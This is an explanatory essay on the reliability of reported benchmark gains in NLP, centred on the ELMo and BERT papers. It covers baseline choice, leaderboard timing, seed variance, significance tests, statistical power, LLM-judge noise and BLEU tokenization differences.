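ELMo's margins over the previous best on SNLI and named entities may also be too small, because the earlier systems had advantages that the table doesn't show. The caption describes the previous best results as single models, but the 88.6 on SNLI comes from averaging the probabilities of two. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference*, combined ESIM, which reads each sentence as a sequence of words and scores 88.0, with a model that follows the sentence's grammatical structure and scores 87.8. Peters and colleagues added ELMo to ESIM alone. Against the next-best system in their comparison, which scored 88.1, ELMo's margin would be 0.6 rather than 0.1. However, the Stanford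 NLP Group's table also lists KIM, another 2017 model from Chen, with 88.6 as a single model, so 0.1 may be the right figure.

According to a key in *Supplemental Material to accompany Deep contextualized word representations*, the earlier named entity recognition system, which scored 91.93, trained on both the training and development sets, while the ELMo system trained only on the training set. More training data usually helps, so ELMo's 0.29-point gain probably understates the difference between the two systems.

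### The two versions of the BERT paper

Google researchers trained BERT, a language model, by hiding words in a large body of text and having the model predict them from the words on both sides. They then fine-tuned it, continuing its training on the examples of one task at a time. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) posted *BERT* in October 2018 and revised it in May 2019. The scores below are the same in both versions, but the gains differ because the researchers changed or corrected what they compared the scores with.

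| Result | BERT's score | Gain in October 2018 | Gain in May 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiNLI (accuracy) | 86.7 | 5.6 in the abstract, 4.7 in the text, 4.6 from the table | 4.6 |
| SWAG (accuracy) | 86.3 | 27.1 over ESIM with ELMo | 27.1 over ESIM with ELMo, 8.3 over OpenAI's GPT |
| Named entities (F1) | 92.8 | 0.2 over the best known result | none: 0.3 below the best system listed |

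MultiNLI is called MNLI in GLUE. The previous best score was 82.1, from GPT, a language model that OpenAI had released earlier in 2018, so 4.6 is correct. A gain of 5.6 would need an earlier score of 81.1, which no system in the table has. The mistake was in the abstract, where most readers would have found the number. ELMo's supplement contains a similar mistake, giving the gain over the SQuAD baseline as 4.2 points where the main table has 4.7.

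Both versions of the BERT paper correctly report a 27.1-point gain on SWAG, a set of 113,000 items in which a system picks the most likely continuation of a sentence from four options. The gain is measured from ESIM with ELMo, the baseline that SWAG's creators published with the dataset, which scored 59.2. GPT scored 78.0, so it had already made more than two thirds of that gain. The October version compared BERT with GPT on GLUE, so the BERT team knew of the stronger competitor, but the May version doesn't date GPT's SWAG score, which may not have been available in October. SWAG was also new, and the only published scores on a new benchmark are often its creators' own baselines, which makes very large gains easy.

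The comparison on named entities changed most. In October 2018 the best earlier result Devlin and colleagues knew of was 92.6. But Akbik, Blythe and Vollgraf (2018) had reported 93.09 in *Contextual String Embeddings for Sequence Labeling* at a conference in August, about seven weeks before the first version of the BERT paper appeared, so BERT had not set a record by the published numbers. The May version lists the 93.1 and describes BERT as competitive with the state of the art.

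A few weeks later, the 93.09 turned out to be wrong. Akbik, Bergmann and Vollgraf (2019) explain in a footnote to *Pooled Contextualized Embeddings for Named Entity Recognition* that they had run the official scoring script on a tagging format with a special mark for one-word names, which the script wasn't built to handle. Repeating the experiment gave 92.86 ± 0.08, about the same as BERT's 92.8. BERT's margin on this task therefore went from +0.2 to −0.3 to about zero, while its own score never changed. The last comparison still isn't quite equal, because Akbik and colleagues also trained their final models on the development data. Devlin and colleagues report a development score for BERT, which suggests that they kept that data out of training.

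Both versions of the BERT paper claim the best results on eleven tasks, but one of the tasks differs. The October version counts eight GLUE tasks, SQuAD 1.1, named entity recognition and SWAG. It leaves out the ninth GLUE task, WNLI, which the paper calls problematic. By May, BERT's named entity result was no longer the best, and SQuAD 2.0, where BERT's leaderboard entry dates from November 2018, replaced it in the count. If GLUE counts as one benchmark, the total is four in either version.

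### Ensembles, extra data, unpublished systems and dates

BERT's gain on SQuAD 1.1 can be reported as several different margins, depending on which earlier result it is measured from. The scores in the table below come from Stanford's leaderboard, which lists them to three decimal places. Microsoft Research Asia built nlnet, and the Reinforced Mnemonic Reader was the best published ensemble in Devlin and colleagues' comparison.

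| BERT system | Compared with | Gain in F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble, 93.160 | nlnet ensemble, 91.677 | 1.5 |
| Single model, 91.835 | nlnet single model, 90.133 | 1.7 |
| Single model, 91.835 | nlnet ensemble, 91.677 | 0.2 |
| Ensemble, 93.160 | nlnet single model, 90.133 | 3.0 |
| Ensemble, 93.160 | Reinforced Mnemonic Reader ensemble, 88.533 | 4.6 |
| Single model, 91.835 | ELMo single model, 85.833 | 6.0 |

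The 3.0-point gain is the less reliable figure, because it includes the benefit of combining seven models. The 0.2-point gain is biased against BERT, which makes it impressive, since a single BERT model had a higher F1 than the best ensemble on the leaderboard. On exact match the single model was behind, at 85.1 against 86.0. ELMo's single model likewise beat the best earlier ensembles on role labelling and coreference, by 1.2 and 1.6 points, but scored below them on SQuAD and SNLI.

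Devlin and colleagues report a 1.5-point gain for their ensemble, measured against the best earlier ensemble. They report a 1.3-point gain for the single model, although the table in the October version gives a gain of 1.7 over the best earlier single model. They may have subtracted the wrong row, since BERT's single model was 1.3 points ahead of the second-placed ensemble, Google's QANet, which scored 90.5. The May version repeats the 1.3 but no longer lists the best single systems from the leaderboard, so readers can't check it.

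Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned the two BERT systems in these rows on TriviaQA, another question-answering dataset, before fine-tuning them on SQuAD. They justify the extra data by noting that other leaderboard systems could also use any public data. On the development set, TriviaQA added 0.2 F1 to the single model and 0.4 to the ensemble. They give no test scores without it, but if the effect on the test set was the same, the ensemble's margin over nlnet would shrink from 1.5 to about 1.1 without TriviaQA. Whether that would be a fairer figure depends on what Microsoft had trained nlnet on, which outsiders could not tell because the top entries had no up-to-date public description.

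Some leaderboard entries have no published description, so authors must choose between comparing with the best published system and comparing with the best on the leaderboard. NLP-progress, a site that tracks the best results on language tasks, lists published models for MultiNLI and notes that the entries on the official leaderboards don't correspond to published models. A published system is more useful for finding out why a new method scores higher, because its data and design are known, but it may score well below the leaderboard's best. On SQuAD 1.1, BERT's ensemble was 4.6 points ahead of the best published ensemble and only 1.5 ahead of the best on the leaderboard. Devlin and colleagues put the smaller figure in the BERT paper's abstract. They also note that QANet had improved substantially since its paper came out, so even a published description may not match the leaderboard entry.

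The size of a gain over a leaderboard also depends on the date of the comparison. BERT's SQuAD 1.1 entry is dated 5 October 2018. Microsoft had submitted an nlnet ensemble with 91.2 on 9 September and a better one on 26 September. The gain of BERT's ensemble would have been 2.7 at the beginning of September, when QANet was first, and 2.0 in the middle of the month. After the 26th it was 1.5.

On SQuAD 2.0 the timing was closer still. BERT's entry, dated 8 November 2018, scored 83.1. The 5.1-point gain in the abstract is measured from a system called F-Net, which had reached 78.0 three days earlier. Measured from the previous leader, at 77.1, the gain would be 6.0. On 6 November, Alibaba submitted a system that already used BERT and scored 80.2, which would reduce Google's gain to 2.9. Devlin and colleagues leave out all entries that contain BERT, which is the right choice here because the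 comparison is meant to show what BERT adds to everything before it. Without the exclusion, the gain would have been negative by 10 December, when they read the leaderboard for the May version, because an ensemble built on BERT had by then reached 85.3.

A reported gain can also go out of date when later systems pass it. Peters and colleagues state in a footnote that ELMo led the SQuAD leaderboard as of 17 November 2017. An ensemble from Microsoft passed ELMo's ensemble on 17 December, and a single model from Alibaba passed ELMo's single model on 28 December. When the paper appeared at a conference in June 2018, the best single model on the leaderboard scored 88.9, three points more than ELMo's. The footnote is accurate, but the introduction makes the claim without a date, so its readers could have thought that ELMo still held the record.

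SNLI has no official leaderboard, so the previous best depends on which papers the researchers have found. Peters and colleagues report that their ensemble reached 89.3% accuracy, beating the previous best ensemble at 88.9%. The Stanford NLP Group's table lists a 2017 KIM ensemble at 89.1%, which would reduce the gain from 0.4 to 0.2 points. It also lists two other 2018 ensembles, DR-BiLSTM and CAFE, at 89.3%.

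### BERT's large margins after these corrections

Most of BERT's gains remain after these problems are taken into account. On SQuAD 2.0, the 5.1-point gain is measured from the best leaderboard system of any kind that didn't use BERT, and BERT achieved it with a single model, without TriviaQA. The best published system, an ensemble, scored 74.9, which is 8.2 points below BERT's single model. The SQuAD results also held up when researchers at Facebook and the University of Washington submitted a single model labelled as the original BERT in July 2019. It scored 91.3 on version 1.1 and 83.3 on version 2.0, both more than a point above the best single systems before BERT.

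On GLUE, the abstract gives a gain of 7.7 points, from GPT's 72.8 to 80.5. Without WNLI, the average gain over GPT is 7.0. GPT was the best earlier system overall, but on half of the eight tasks some other system had done better:

| Task | GPT | Best earlier result | BERT (large) | Gain over GPT | Gain over best earlier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 | 91.3 | 93.2 | 94.9 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
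| STS-B | 80.0 | 81.0 | 86.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| MRPC | 82.3 | 86.0 | 89.3 | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| RTE | 56.0 | 61.7 | 70.1 | 14.1 | 8.4 |

BERT's average gain falls from 7.0 to 5.6 points when measured from the best earlier result on each task. This is a harsher test than usual, since no single earlier system had all of those scores, but BERT still scores higher on all eight tasks. Other researchers later found that BERT would have scored higher with more training, so its lead could have been larger.

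Part of BERT's lead over GPT comes from size. The large BERT has 340 million parameters, but Devlin and colleagues also trained a smaller one with 110 million to match GPT. The smaller BERT scores 4.5 points more than GPT on average, so about 2.5 of the 7.0 points came with the larger model. It also beats the best earlier result on every task, but its margin on SST-2 is only 0.3 points, which doesn't fit Devlin and colleagues' description of a "substantial margin" on all tasks.

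Comparing BERT with a GPT model of the same size doesn't isolate the effect of Devlin and colleagues' idea, training on the words to both the left and the right, because BERT also had more training text. As a baseline, they therefore trained a version of the smaller BERT that reads only from left to right, on the same text and with the same fine-tuning. They compared it with a two-directional version, and both skipped BERT's second training task, predicting whether one sentence follows another. On the MultiNLI development set the two-directional model scored 83.9 and the left-to-right model 82.1, a gain of 1.8 points.

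On SQuAD the same comparison gave 87.9 against 77.8, a gain of 10.1. Devlin and colleagues recognised that a left-to-right model is poorly suited to marking where an answer starts, because it hasn't yet seen the words that follow. They therefore added a small bidirectional network on top of it during fine-tuning, which raised its score to 84.9 and cut the gain to 3.0. They report both results. The added network didn't help on MultiNLI, where the gain stayed at 1.8.

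## When a small margin is a real difference

Even a gain over the right baseline can be luck. ELMo's 0.1-point lead over the previous best score on SNLI could have been three times as large, or negative, with different test pairs or another training run.

Chance enters a benchmark score in four places. The test set is a sample, and a system might get a few more or fewer items wrong on another sample of the same size. Training starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order, so two runs with different seeds produce somewhat different models. A language model usually draws each word at random from a range of likely ones, so the same model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Finally, when researchers run a system several times and publish only the best score, that score is partly due to luck.

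Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) explain in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that which sources of uncertainty matter depends on the claim. If the claim is only that one trained model outscored another on a particular test set, there is no uncertainty, because the correct answers can be counted. If the claim is that the model is better on new text of the same kind, the result depends on which examples happened to be in the test set. If the claim is that the training method is better, the result also depends on the random seeds used in training. A paper about a new method needs to support this last claim.

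### The standard error of an accuracy

Suppose a system would answer a share *p* of all possible items correctly, and researchers test it on *n* of them. Its score then varies from one test set to another with a standard deviation of

√(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

This is the standard error. About two thirds of scores fall within one standard error of the true accuracy, and 95% fall within 1.96.

SNLI's test set has 9,824 labelled pairs, according to *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (2016). ELMo's 88.7% accuracy has a standard error of √(0.887 × 0.113 / 9,824) = 0.32 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 88.1% to 89.3%. Ten entries from 2016 to 2018 in the Stanford NLP Group's table score between 88.0% and 88.8%, nearly all within that interval.

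Halving a score's standard error takes four times as many test items. The best SWE-bench Verified entry of July 2026 fixed 396 of 500 bugs, a score with a standard error of 1.8 points, or nine bugs.

Treating the two scores as independent overstates the noise, because both systems labeled the same pairs. Under that assumption, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large as that of a single score. On SNLI that is 0.45 points, more than four times ELMo's margin.

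### Paired tests

An unusually hard test set lowers both scores, so it affects the difference between them much less. Items that both systems get right, or both get wrong, carry no information about which is better. McNemar's test, the standard test for comparing two classifiers on the same items, therefore uses only the items where one system is right and the other is wrong. If *b* is the number that only the new system gets right and *c* the number that only the old one gets right, the test statistic is

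(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

If the systems are equally good, each of these items is like a coin toss, so the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Researchers conventionally call a result above 3.84 significant.

The test requires both systems' answers to every item. Without them, the calculation for ELMo needs an assumption. Suppose exactly one of ELMo and the previous best system was right on 5% of the SNLI pairs, or about 490. With a lead of about ten pairs, ELMo alone would be right on 250 and the previous system alone on 240, which gives a statistic of 10² / 490 = 0.20. Two equally good systems would be at least ten pairs apart about 65% of the time.

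With 490 disagreements between the two systems, the lead would have to be at least 44 pairs (267 against 223), or 0.45 points, to be significant. An unpaired test would require a lead of about 0.9 points. The more the two systems agree, the smaller the lead the paired test can detect. Still, ELMo's ten-pair lead would be significant only if the systems had disagreed on 26 pairs or fewer (18 against 8), which is implausible for two separately trained models. A formula that Card and colleagues fitted to the predictions of ten strong GLUE models suggests a disagreement rate of about 7% at SNLI's level of accuracy, which would raise the required lead above 44 pairs.

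ELMo's gain of about 69 pairs over its own baseline passes the same test, with a statistic of about 9.7 at 5% disagreement and 6.9 at 7%. There is therefore good evidence that ELMo improved on its baseline on SNLI, but almost none that it beat the earlier record.

McNemar's test works for accuracy, where each answer is right or wrong. For F1, Card and colleagues recommend a randomization test. The researcher swaps the two systems' answers on randomly chosen items, recalculates the difference in F1 and repeats this thousands of times. The original difference is statistically significant if swapping rarely produces one as large.

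Even larger test sets can be too small to detect the gaps between models. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) used paired tests to check whether the test sets behind current leaderboards were large enough to detect the reported gaps. They were too small for 11 of 40 pairwise rankings on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and for four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions.

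### Training seeds and the best of several runs

A paired test compares two trained models, and either might have scored differently with another random seed. In *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, Reimers and Gurevych (2017) measured this effect on two named entity recognition systems from 2016. Ma and Hovy had reported an F1 of 91.21 and concluded that their system was a significant improvement on the one by Lample and colleagues, which had scored 90.94. Reimers and Gurevych reran both systems many times, changing only the seed.

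| System | Published F1 | Runs | Lowest | Median | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ma and Hovy | 91.21 | 86 | 89.99 | 90.64 | 91.00 |
| Lample and colleagues | 90.94 | 41 | 90.19 | 90.81 | 91.14 |

In these runs, Lample's system had the higher median and varied less, reversing the published order. None of the 86 runs of Ma and Hovy's system reached its published score. The two systems differ mainly in how they build a word's representation from its letters. When Reimers and Gurevych kept everything else the same, they found no significant difference between the two approaches on this task.

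The gap between the best and worst runs of Ma and Hovy's system was statistically significant, even after a correction for the number of seeds. A significance test on one run per system can therefore give a significant result even when both runs come from the same program. In *Verification, Reproduction and Replication of NLP Experiments*, Çöltekin (2020) trained a grammatical parser ten times on each of 90 collections of annotated sentences, and the best and worst runs differed significantly on every collection.

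Reimers and Gurevych also trained 1,830 network designs twice each, across five tasks. On the named entity benchmark that ELMo and BERT used, the median difference between two seeds was 0.38 points, and one pair in twenty differed by more than 1.08. Those networks were an older type than BERT, but if BERT's scores vary even half as much between seeds, one run per system could not show whether BERT was better or worse than the best earlier system, which scored within 0.3 points of it.

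Peters and colleagues averaged ELMo's SNLI score over five runs with different seeds. The "± 0.17" beside the score is the standard deviation of those runs, so the average has a standard error of about 0.08. The previous best score has no reported standard deviation. If it came from a single run, and scores for that model varied as much between seeds, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 0.19 from the seeds alone, almost twice ELMo's margin.

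Peters and colleagues say they report a mean and standard deviation over five runs for named entity recognition and SST-5 because those test sets are small. Repeated runs help with small test sets, where each changed answer moves the score more. But all five runs use the same test examples, so averaging them doesn't reduce the effect of which examples happened to be in the test.

Publishing the best run instead of the average makes seed noise look like a gain. If scores are normally distributed, the best of five runs is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of twenty is 1.9 above. With ELMo's standard deviation of 0.17, the best of five would score about 88.9 on SNLI, tripling the margin over the previous record without any change to the method.

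Choosing the run by its development score avoids this bias, but it is close to choosing at random. Reimers and Gurevych found a rank correlation of only 0.23 between the development and test scores of Lample's system. The run with the best development score, 94.44, got 90.31 on the test set, near the bottom of the range. The second best, at 94.28, got 91.00, near the top.

Ulmer, Bassignana and colleagues (2022) advise, in *Experimental Standards for Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing Research*, that researchers train several models per method and decide how many from the variation they see. Three is often too few to detect a real difference. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) tested small changes to text and image classifiers with three seeds each. Single runs often showed gains of 0.46 to 2.29 points, but none was significant under the paper's paired test. That test cannot reach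 significance at the 0.05 level with three seeds, though the paper presents the result as useful caution. The test flips the signs of the differences at random to see how often chance matches the result. Three differences have only eight combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/8, or 0.25. At least six seeds are needed to get below 0.05.

### Statistical power, and why lucky gains look large

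A result that isn't significant may mean that there is no gain or that the test was too small to detect one. Statistical power is the probability that an experiment finds a significant difference when a difference of a given size exists. By convention, 80% power is adequate. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest gain for which a test has 80% power. For a paired comparison of accuracies, it is roughly 2.8 × √(*d* / *n*), where *d* is the share of items on which only one system is right and *n* is the number of items.

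If two models disagree on 5% of SNLI's test pairs, the minimum detectable effect is 0.63 points. Detecting a true gain of 0.1 points would take about 392,000 pairs, 40 times the size of the test set.

Card and colleagues estimated the minimum detectable effect for SQuAD 2.0 and the GLUE tasks scored by accuracy, given the best scores in May 2020. They compared it with the average gain in papers that claimed a new best result. For SQuAD, they used exact-match gains from the leaderboard.

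| Benchmark | Test items (rounded) | Minimum detectable effect | Average claimed gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WNLI | 150 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,700 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,800 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 5,500 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| MNLI, familiar genres | 9,800 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| MNLI, unfamiliar genres | 9,800 | 0.68 | 1.29 |
| QQP | 391,000 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 8,900 | 0.56 | 2.23 |

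SNLI isn't in the table, but MNLI has the same three labels and almost as many test items, and its 0.67 is close to the estimate above. On the three smallest test sets, the average claimed gain was well below what the test could reliably detect. The smaller BERT's 0.3-point margin on SST-2 is also too small to detect reliably.

The averages also overstate the gains of later papers, because they include the large early gains from BERT. The next improvement that Card and colleagues predicted from the trend was below the minimum detectable effect on every benchmark in the table except QNLI. They suggested no longer using MRPC and SST-2 to compare models.

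They also examined 57 claims of improvement in 14 papers, most of which had no significance test on the test set. They estimated that 46% of the comparisons had adequate power and that 51% would have been significant. They based these estimates on typical disagreement rates because they didn't have the predictions for each comparison.

Low power also makes significant gains look larger than they are. Card and colleagues give an example with 500 test items, the size of SWE-bench Verified. The new system is truly 2 points better and the two systems disagree on 10% of items, so the new system should win 30 items and lose 20. With 50 disagreements, a lead must be at least 14 items, or 2.8 points, to be significant. The true lead is 10 items, so a measured gain can be significant only if it overestimates the true one.

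The power in this example is about 25%, and the significant results overstate the true gain of 2 points by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, the power rises to almost 80% and the exaggeration falls to a factor of 1.1. If researchers publish mainly significant results, the published gains from small test sets will be too large, even when every calculation is correct.

When a test has very low power, a significant result can also favour the worse system. If ELMo's true advantage on SNLI were exactly 0.1 points and the two systems disagreed on 5% of examples, the difference would be significant in either direction only about 7% of the time. Any significant gain would be at least four times the true one, and about one significant result in nine would favour the other system.

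### Reasoning models on thirty questions

Researchers can fine-tune a classifier several times, but few groups can train a large language model more than once. They can, however, run the trained model repeatedly, and its answers vary. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) studied this variation by running nine open models on mathematics benchmarks with 20 seeds each. The seeds change the random choice of words in a model's answers, but not the model itself.

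One of the benchmarks, AIME'24, consists of the 30 questions from the 2024 AIME competitions, so each correct answer is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues write that scores have a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across seeds. Their results table lists standard deviations mostly between 3 and 9 on AIME'24, so 5 to 15 is probably the gap between a model's best and worst runs. Either way, a single run is weak evidence for a gain of a few points.

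They then re-evaluated models that other groups had made from the same base model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. They used the same software and hardware for all of them, tuned the sampling settings for each model and averaged ten runs. These are some of the results, with standard deviations across runs:

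| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. In the re-evaluation, the three Open-RS models scored 0.2, 2.6 and 1.0 points above the base model on AIME'24. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that the improvements are entirely within the variation between the base model's runs, and that only DeepScaleR improves robustly across benchmarks.

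The first conclusion is a little too strong. The spread of single runs is the right measure of noise for a paper that reports one run, but an average of ten runs is about three times as precise. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of 2 to 3 points here. STILL-3, FastCuRL and DeepScaleR all beat the base model on AIME'24 by more than this noise from sampling answers. On AIME'25, the next year's questions, STILL-3's lead shrinks from 6.0 points to 1.7, while DeepScaleR still leads by 8.0.

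Rerunning a model also doesn't make up for a short test. If AIME'24 were a random sample of questions, a score of 28.7% on its 30 questions would have a standard error of 8.3 points. The base model's standard deviation across runs is only 4.8 points, because it nearly always solves some questions and almost never solves others. The rest of the uncertainty comes from which questions are on the test, which reruns can't reduce. Averaging ten runs would lower the standard error only from 8.3 to about 6.9 points.

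Repeated sampling helps more when each question's outcome varies a lot from run to run. In a worked example by Evan Miller (not the Miller of the SQuAD study), cited in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), sampling more answers per question cut the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%.

Some of the variation Hochlehnert and colleagues found comes from the evaluation setup rather than chance. The same model scored up to 8 points differently on AIME'24 on different computer clusters, and changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words, moved scores by up to 15 points. Running more seeds doesn't remove such differences if the competing systems ran on different setups.

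Large gains are visible even on a test of 30 questions, such as AIME'24. OpenThinker, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on examples of worked reasoning, scored 30.5 on it, compared with 12.3 for the model it started from.

### Benchmarks with a language model as judge

When a language model grades the responses, as on MT-Bench, the judge adds noise that accuracy benchmarks don't have. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (September 2026), Atul Anand estimated how large a difference between two systems must be to stand out from this noise. Nine judges graded up to 59 systems on four sets of questions. Most of the systems were one of 14 models with one of three prompts. Each judge graded every response three times on a scale from 0 to 5.

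Having every judge grade every system on the same questions made it possible to separate the reasons why grades vary. A hard question lowers all systems' grades and a strict judge marks all of them down, so neither affects the difference between two systems. Four other sources do. For MT-Bench with one judge and one round of grading, they contribute roughly these amounts to the variance of a system's average grade:

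| Source of noise | 30 questions | 80 questions | Unlimited questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some questions suit some systems better | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0 |
| The judge grades some systems more generously than other judges do | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| The judge does so only on some questions | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0 |
| The judge grades the same response differently on another try | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0 |
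| Total | 0.052 | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| Smallest detectable difference, in points | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

The last row is 1.96 × √(2 × total). The 2 is there because both systems' averages vary. Anand calls the result the minimum detectable difference, or floor. He reports the floors for 30 and 80 questions, and the breakdown is calculated from the variances and floors in his paper. Adding questions reduces every source of variance except the judge's general preference for certain systems, so with one judge the floor never falls below 0.47. Adding judges lowers it.

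At each benchmark's usual number of questions, the floors range from 0.41 to 1.24 points. The median of the 60 published gains that Anand could convert to the same scale is 0.28, which is below every floor. Only MT-Bench has enough published gains for a direct comparison. Its usual 80 questions give a floor of 0.54, and all 17 published gains on it are smaller, with a median of 0.17.

The 17 improvements may be real, but the evaluations were too coarse to confirm them. Several choices in the audit also make the floor high. The nine judges include a deliberately weak one and an outdated one, which increases disagreement. Anand's grading instructions also separate systems less well than MT-Bench's, which lower the floor from 0.61 to 0.56 on matched questions. Most of the other 43 gains come from benchmarks whose floors he didn't measure, so he treats the share that falls below a floor, 60 to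 73%, as an upper bound.

The judge's preferences count as noise only if a paper claims that a system is better in general. If it claims only that one particular judge gives the system higher grades, the 0.029 is left out and MT-Bench's floor at 80 questions falls to about 0.25, but more than half of the 17 gains are still too small. The audit is lenient in one respect, because its floor is the point where a difference becomes significant, and a test would detect a true difference of that size only half the time. For the 80% power that Card and colleagues ask for, the floor would have to be about 1.4 times as high.

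Asking judges to compare two responses works much better than asking them to grade each one, because they agree far more. But the gains that papers claim from these comparisons are often small too. The 53 published win-rate gains have a median of 7.0 percentage points, and 70% of them are below the floor of about 10 points at the usual number of questions. A system also won 8.6 points more often when the judge saw its response first, so an evaluation that doesn't alternate the order can produce a typical gain from position alone.

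### When small gains add up

Progress often consists of small steps. Ten real improvements of 0.3 points add up to 3 points, which would be easy to detect on a test set of SNLI's size, although each step alone would probably go undetected. Ignoring every gain below the threshold would therefore discard all 3 points.

But published gains don't simply add up. If each paper measures its gain over the previous record on the same test set, the gains sum to the last record minus the first, and most of the luck in between cancels out. The luck doesn't cancel when each paper measures from its own baseline, and because lucky results are more likely to be published, the sum of ten such gains includes the luck in all ten. Comparing the original system directly with one that has all ten changes would show how much of the total is real.

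Small gains are also convincing when they recur under many conditions. Reimers and Gurevych compared two ways of building the last layer of a network that labels words. One picks each word's label separately, and the other, a conditional random field (CRF), picks the labels for the whole sentence together. They trained both versions of several hundred network designs, with these results:

| Task | Median difference between two seeds | Median gain from the CRF | Designs in which the CRF scored higher |
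| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.17 | 0.20 | 81% of 111 |
| Finding phrases | 0.17 | 0.38 | 95% of 229 |
| Named entities | 0.38 | 0.66 | 91% of 232 |
| All mentions of entities | 0.72 | 0.84 | 87% of 210 |
| Finding events | 0.43 | −0.15 | 38% of 202 |

On part-of-speech tagging, the CRF's gain of 0.20 points is hardly larger than the difference between two seeds, so one pair of runs would not show that the CRF is better. But the CRF won in 90 of 111 designs, where chance would give about 55, and luck would almost never produce a gap that large. The CRF usually did worse on event labels, which depend little on the labels of neighbouring words.

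Averaging over many datasets has a similar effect. In Çöltekin's experiment, the parser's scores on a collection of sentences differed by an average of 1.30 points between the best and worst of ten seeds. He points out that systems next to each other in a 2018 parsing competition were less than 0.20 points apart, so their order could have depended on the seed. But those gaps are between averages over all the collections. If the seed's effect on each collection is independent, averaging over 90 of them shrinks the spread from 1.30 to about 0.14. The seed could easily reverse a gap of 0.05, but is unlikely to explain one close to 0.20.

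ELMo's results can be read this way too. It beat the previous best single-model score on all six tasks. If each comparison were a coin toss, six wins out of six would happen once in 64 tries. That is reasonable evidence that ELMo is a useful addition to language models of its time, although the researchers chose the six tasks themselves and might have left out a task where it failed. The four margins of 1.0 points or more already provide most of the evidence for this claim about ELMo across tasks. The six wins don't strengthen the claim of a new record on SNLI, which still depends on a margin of ten sentence pairs.

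## Baseline scores copied from earlier papers

Most of the "previous best" scores in the ELMo and BERT comparisons came from other groups' papers or from leaderboards. Lin (2018), in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, describes this as the custom in NLP. Researchers copy the results table from a recent paper that covers the state of the art and add a row for their own model, so the table passes from paper to paper as an informal leaderboard. Lin meant this as praise, in contrast to Lin's own field of search engines, where researchers often chose which systems to compare against and left out better ones.

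Copying baseline scores saves researchers from retraining old systems. It also shows each system as its own developers ran it, and they had the most reason to make it work well. Copied scores are also comparable with one another when the benchmark's organisers do the scoring, as Stanford does for SQuAD.

Sometimes researchers can only copy a baseline score, because the model has been shut down. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers published since 2018 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research. Of these, 20,575 use a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which outsiders can run only through the company's servers. By June 2026 the companies had shut down at least one of the models used in 7,067 of those papers, about a third. In 1,348 papers, all the closed models had been shut down.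 Later researchers can copy the scores of those models but can't check them. They may not even know exactly which model produced a score, since only 14% of the mentions of closed models give the exact version.

A copied baseline score can mislead if it was measured differently from the new score, if the table lacks a stronger competitor, or if someone has since got a higher score with the baseline method.

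### Scores measured in different ways

Machine translation has the best-documented cases. Its usual metric, BLEU, scores a system's translation from 0 to 100 by counting how many of its words and two-, three- and four-word sequences also appear in a human reference translation. It lowers the score of translations that are too short. Before counting, a program splits both texts into units called tokens. It may treat "rich-text" as one token or two, and it may or may not separate a full stop from the word before it. These choices change the number of matches even though the translation stays the same.

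Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, measured the size of the effect. He took the output of one translation system for twelve language directions and scored it after preparing the texts in several common ways. These are the scores from German to English:

| Preparation of the texts | BLEU |
| --- | --- |
| Widely used tokenizer | 31.2 |
| Same, with hyphenated words split | 31.7 |
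| Official script of the annual translation competition | 33.0 |
| Official script, ignoring capital letters | 34.2 |

The first three scores differ by up to 1.8 points, the largest range among the twelve directions, where the average was about 1 point. Ignoring capital letters adds another 1.2 points here, and papers don't always state whether they did so. Many translation papers claim gains smaller than these differences, so a one-point gain over a copied baseline could come entirely from the tokenizer.

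Post also points out a mistake that would raise scores much more. Older translation systems replaced rare words with a placeholder, and if researchers accidentally did the same to the reference, the placeholders would match each other. In Post's test, this raised the English–Finnish score from 22.2 to 25.4.

To allow for differences in how papers compute their scores, a reader has to know what each paper did. Post tried to find this out for seven influential papers and couldn't for four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. The test set can also be ambiguous. The 2014 English–German set exists in two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences, and many papers don't say which they used.

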